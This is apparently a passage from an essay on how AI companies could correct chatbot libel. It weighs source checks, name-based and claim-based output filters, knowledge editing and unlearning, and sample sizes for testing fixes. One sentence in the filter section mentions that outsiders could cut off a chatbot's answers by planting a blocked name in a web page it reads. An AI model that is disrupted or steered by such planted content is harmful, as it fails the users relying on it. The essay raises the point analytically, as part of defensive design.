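American, Canadian and German courts assign the burden of proof differently, but they made those rules for lawsuits, not for a complaints desk that has to decide within days. Marsh cannot easily prove that nobody has ever accused him, whereas the company can check what its system retrieved and search for a source. The company should therefore look first and, if it finds no source, block the accusation without asking Marsh for more. If it finds a newspaper report, Marsh should have to produce something that contradicts the report, such as a court record, or take the matter up with the newspaper.

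This follows Volokh's distinction between invented quotations and genuine disputes, and it is sensible because the mistakes it risks do less harm. Blocking an accusation that no source supports does readers little harm, even if Marsh is lying, because they had no good reason to believe it, whereas blocking a documented one may do future patients considerable harm.

A case in which the model merges two people falls between these cases. If a different Daniel Marsh in Tampa committed the fraud, the company will find a real report, and a hurried employee could reject the complaint because of it. The employee has to check whether the report describes the man who is complaining, and should also verify the complainant's identity, since the Tampa man has reason to write in under the same name.

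### Source pages, filters and weights

The company's next step depends on where the error arose. If the software misread a search result, the company can stop using that page for questions about Marsh. This is quick and doesn't change the model. But the page may be accurate, as the law firm's article in the Munich case apparently was, and the company should keep using it for questions about the people it describes. A search may also return other pages that cause the same confusion.

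The company can add a correction instead, like the ones that later appeared in Google's results about Ashley MacIsaac and the Munich publishers. A correction helps readers who have already seen the accusation, but it introduces the accusation to everyone else. A patient who only wants Marsh's opening hours should not be told that he isn't a fraudster, so the correction belongs only in answers where the confusion is likely.

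An output filter works whatever the cause of the falsehood, because it checks the finished answer, but it is hard to decide what the filter should match. In late 2024, for example, users noticed that ChatGPT would not print the name "David Mayer". It broke off mid-answer and displayed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect, among them Brian Hood, the Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a sexual harassment allegation. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and restored it.

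The filter presumably stopped ChatGPT from accusing Hood of bribery, but it also stopped answers about his work as mayor and about any other Brian Hood. Such a filter could keep employers and customers from finding a person through ChatGPT, which some complainants would reasonably regard as a second injury. Outsiders could also interrupt a chat by hiding a blocked name in a web page that ChatGPT read.

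A better filter would match the claim rather than the name. A second language model could read each answer that mentions Marsh and judge whether it accuses him of fraud, which would catch paraphrases that a word search would miss. This would take more computing time, and the second model would make mistakes of its own, such as blocking "Marsh was never accused of fraud". Volokh makes a related suggestion in The Volokh Conspiracy, that a program should automatically recheck its own answer when the text seems to allege misconduct.

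The remaining option is to change the model, which is what noyb wants for Holmen. One method, called knowledge editing, adjusts a small part of the weights so that the model answers one question differently, without retraining it from scratch. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) explains the usual tests with Superman. If researchers edit the fictional universe he belongs to, the model should give the new answer, even when the question is reworded, and still correctly name the holder of baseball's home-run record. The paper is about "surface compliance", in which a model gives the edited answer without having learned it.

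Correcting one false statement in a model may leave related ones in place, which is a serious problem when the statement is libelous. An edited model might answer "Has Daniel Marsh committed fraud?" correctly and still mention billing irregularities when somebody asks why his practice closed. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, reports that edited models fail to update related facts, though larger models do better. Edits to famous subjects are more likely to produce contradictions because the model has learned more about them, so this problem may be smaller for an obscure dentist like Marsh.

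Later training can undo an edit, and many edits can damage the model. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) calls the coexistence of editing and further training "fragile" and warns that current measures of editing may be unreliable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) is about models that break down after a long series of edits. A company receiving complaints every week would have to worry about both problems. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a similar situation. The researchers applied the same 100 removal requests to one small model, OLMo-7B, in three different orders, without restoring the original weights. After 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 requests, they checked whether the earlier ones still held and whether the model had become worse at other tasks.

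Editing methods are improving. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) trains models to reason step by step about edited facts, and reports results roughly 10% better than an earlier method on reworded questions. Accuracy on facts written as ordinary prose stayed above 80%. That is a good research result, but a company that corrected four out of five answers about Marsh would still regularly libel him.

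Unlearning, which tries to make a model forget something, has a similar record. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues showed at a 2025 conference that models put through several common unlearning methods still held about a fifth of the material they were meant to forget. The share rose to more than four fifths when the researchers compressed the weights, as people often do to reduce the memory a model needs. Unlearning suits a false newspaper story that the model has memorised, but not the false murder story about Holmen, which the model probably never stored as a fact. The weights only make such a story a likely continuation after an unfamiliar name, so a model that no longer produces it could still invent a burglary or a tax fraud.

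For now, the most dependable remedy is a filter that recognises the accusation, along with changes to the retrieved pages if they caused the error. Developers should also retrain their models because it can reduce the number of invented crimes across all names, but retraining is a poor way to respond to one person's complaint.

### Twenty thousand answers

A company that has installed a filter still has to check whether it works. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot mentions a regional politician in 20,000 answers a year, and 0.5% of them falsely state that she was convicted of fraud. That makes about 100 publications of the false claim a year. A filter that catches 95% of them leaves about five.

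At the original 0.5% rate, complaints are easy to dismiss because an employee who asks the chatbot about the complainant once will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Even if he asks 100 times, the chance that every answer is clean is 0.995^100, or about 61%. Mark Walters and Fred Riehl failed to reproduce the accusation against Walters after a few attempts, which is weak evidence of how often it would have come up. A company should check its logs for the false statement and should not reject a complaint merely because it could not reproduce the statement.

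After the fix, the company can test whether the false statement now appears in fewer than 0.1% of answers by generating 3,000 answers and checking each one for it. If the true rate were 0.1%, each answer would have a 99.9% chance of being clean, and all 3,000 would be clean just under 5% of the time. If none contains the statement, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

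A filter that meets the target can still fail this test. If it leaves five false answers in 20,000, the true rate is 0.025%, well below the target, but a run of 3,000 answers would still include at least one false one slightly more than half the time. The company could instead plan from the start to test about 4,750 answers and allow one failure. A filter this good would pass that test about two times in three.

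The choice of test questions matters at least as much as their number. Perhaps all the falsehoods come from the 2% of users who ask about her legal troubles, and a quarter of their 400 answers are false, which also makes 100. A random sample of 3,000 answers would include only about 60 on that subject, so the company should test those questions separately and in many wordings. It also needs a reliable way to identify false answers. If its automatic checker detects only 90% of them, finding none in 3,000 answers shows that the rate is below about 0.11%.

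The same calculation should include overblocking. If the filter wrongly stops 1% of the 19,900 accurate answers, readers lose 199 accurate answers while the filter prevents 95 false ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the filter removes each time, since dropping one sentence does far less harm than ending the conversation.

The politician should then get a reply that explains what the company found, what it blocked and how it tested the result. Bloomberg Government also advises companies to log prompts, outputs and moderation decisions, since a record of good-faith efforts may limit punitive damages. The logs would help claimants too. If the falsehood came back, the politician could use them to show what the company had known.

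### People who complain about true statements

The Fourth Circuit warned in *Zeran* that a platform liable after notice would delete whatever people complained about. Copyright law has since supplied a good deal of evidence for that concern. Techdirt reports that anonymous copyright complaints led Google to delist a *Press Gazette* investigation into companies that buy up and exploit news sites, and then another publication's follow-up article. Volokh recounts on The Volokh Conspiracy that after he wrote a law review article about fraudulent takedown demands, somebody claimed to own its copyright and asked Google to delist the law review's copy, but Google did not comply.

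Even rare fraud can be a problem. Tushnet (2014), in *Form v content in DMCA notices*, accepts that most notices are valid but observes that if 1% of 100 million are not, that is still a very large number. Complaining has also become easier. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026), the Irish Data Protection Commission received 45% more contacts in 2025 than in 2024, and an official attributed much of the rise across Europe to people drafting complaints with language models.

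If the company has to look for a source before it corrects a statement, it can reject many false complaints. If a dentist with a real fraud conviction claimed that the chatbot had made it up, an employee would find the court report. The rule works less well when the source is an old local paper that never went online, or when someone has already used a false copyright notice to get the source taken down.

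American copyright law's safeguard against wrongful removal is the counter-notice. A user whose video has come down can object, and the service may put it back within about two weeks unless the copyright owner sues. Tushnet describes research suggesting that people almost never send one, even against notices that look plainly invalid. The safeguard would work even less well for a chatbot's answer, because no user wrote it and nobody learns that it is missing. The company could notify the newspaper whose report it is about to stop using, since the newspaper knows the facts and has a motive to defend them. That would cover sourced accusations, which are the ones most worth protecting.

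A stricter rule would require a court finding before a company has to block anything. This protects true statements best, and a company could reasonably adopt it when a newspaper stands behind the accusation. But it is far too slow for accusations the model invented. Keene's case has run for more than a year without a finding on whether he is serving a life sentence, which anybody can check. Court orders can also be unreliable. Volokh's article covers sham lawsuits that people staged to obtain genuine orders. A sensible scheme would make companies block invented accusations after a complaint and require court findings only for disputes about real sources.

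### Cost, open weights and free speech

Volokh himself takes the cost objection seriously. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he worries that AI companies may be unable to get libel insurance, and that OpenAI could absorb the cost of lawsuits while a new competitor could not. In *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, the law firm Bird & Bird similarly questions whether smaller firms can realistically meet the duties that ruling imposes.

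A duty to correct after a complaint is easier for small companies to meet than a duty to prevent every libel in advance. A start-up with a thousand users will receive few complaints, and a table of blocked claims is cheap to run, though reading the complaints and checking the sources costs more. Developers could offer a shared filter to the companies that build on their models, but its table would list named people and the crimes falsely attributed to them, so it should be shared carefully.

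Once others have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or filter its answers, so the duty to correct would have to fall on whoever runs the copy and shows its output to others. A developer told about a recurring falsehood could still test for it before releasing the next version.

Even if the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as much as a newspaper's, as Volokh thinks, that protection does not defeat his proposal, because newspapers are also liable for knowing falsehoods. He is more concerned about negligence claims. A reporter can be bolder about officials, who have to prove actual malice, but a program may not reliably distinguish officials from private people, so a company afraid of negligence suits might make its answers about both more timid. Liability that depends on notice creates less of this pressure, because it gives a company a reason to block the claims people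 have complained about but no reason to avoid the rest.

A duty to correct can still push companies to remove too much. R Street Institute argues that the DMCA protects services at the expense of their users' speech, because it presses services to remove that speech. Blocking a chatbot's sentence silences no user, which makes the case easier, but readers can lose a true answer without knowing it. A company could reduce that loss by displaying a short message that it has withheld a disputed claim. But a message like that beside Marsh's name would make patients wonder what he had hidden, so it should appear only when the blocked claim has a source. Readers don't need to know about a claim the software invented.

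### The forms that exist now

Companies already accept complaints, though mostly through channels they built for other purposes. Google has feedback buttons under its AI Overviews and a separate online form for legal requests, where it directed the Munich publishers. Wolf River and Keene both say the false claims came back after they complained to Google. OpenAI has offered a privacy portal where people can ask it to correct false statements about them. In its European privacy policy, it has warned that it may be unable to correct every error and has let people ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's output instead. Removal can mean filtering the person's name, with the results Brian Hood experienced.

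A user can also press the thumbs-down button under an answer. This reports a bad answer but may not tell anyone that it libels a real person, and only people who can see the answer can use the button. Marsh usually hears about the accusation from somebody else. He needs a form that works without an account or the original chat, and a person who reads it. He also needs a deadline, which the GDPR already sets in Europe, and a reply he can show to his regulator or his bank.

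Outsiders cannot tell how many such complaints the companies receive, how many they uphold or whether they check that the corrections worked. European law may let them learn a little of this. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the strictest duties, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, and include risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, independent audits and access to data. None of these duties entitles Holmen to have a sentence corrected, but an auditor could ask OpenAI how often its corrections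 last.
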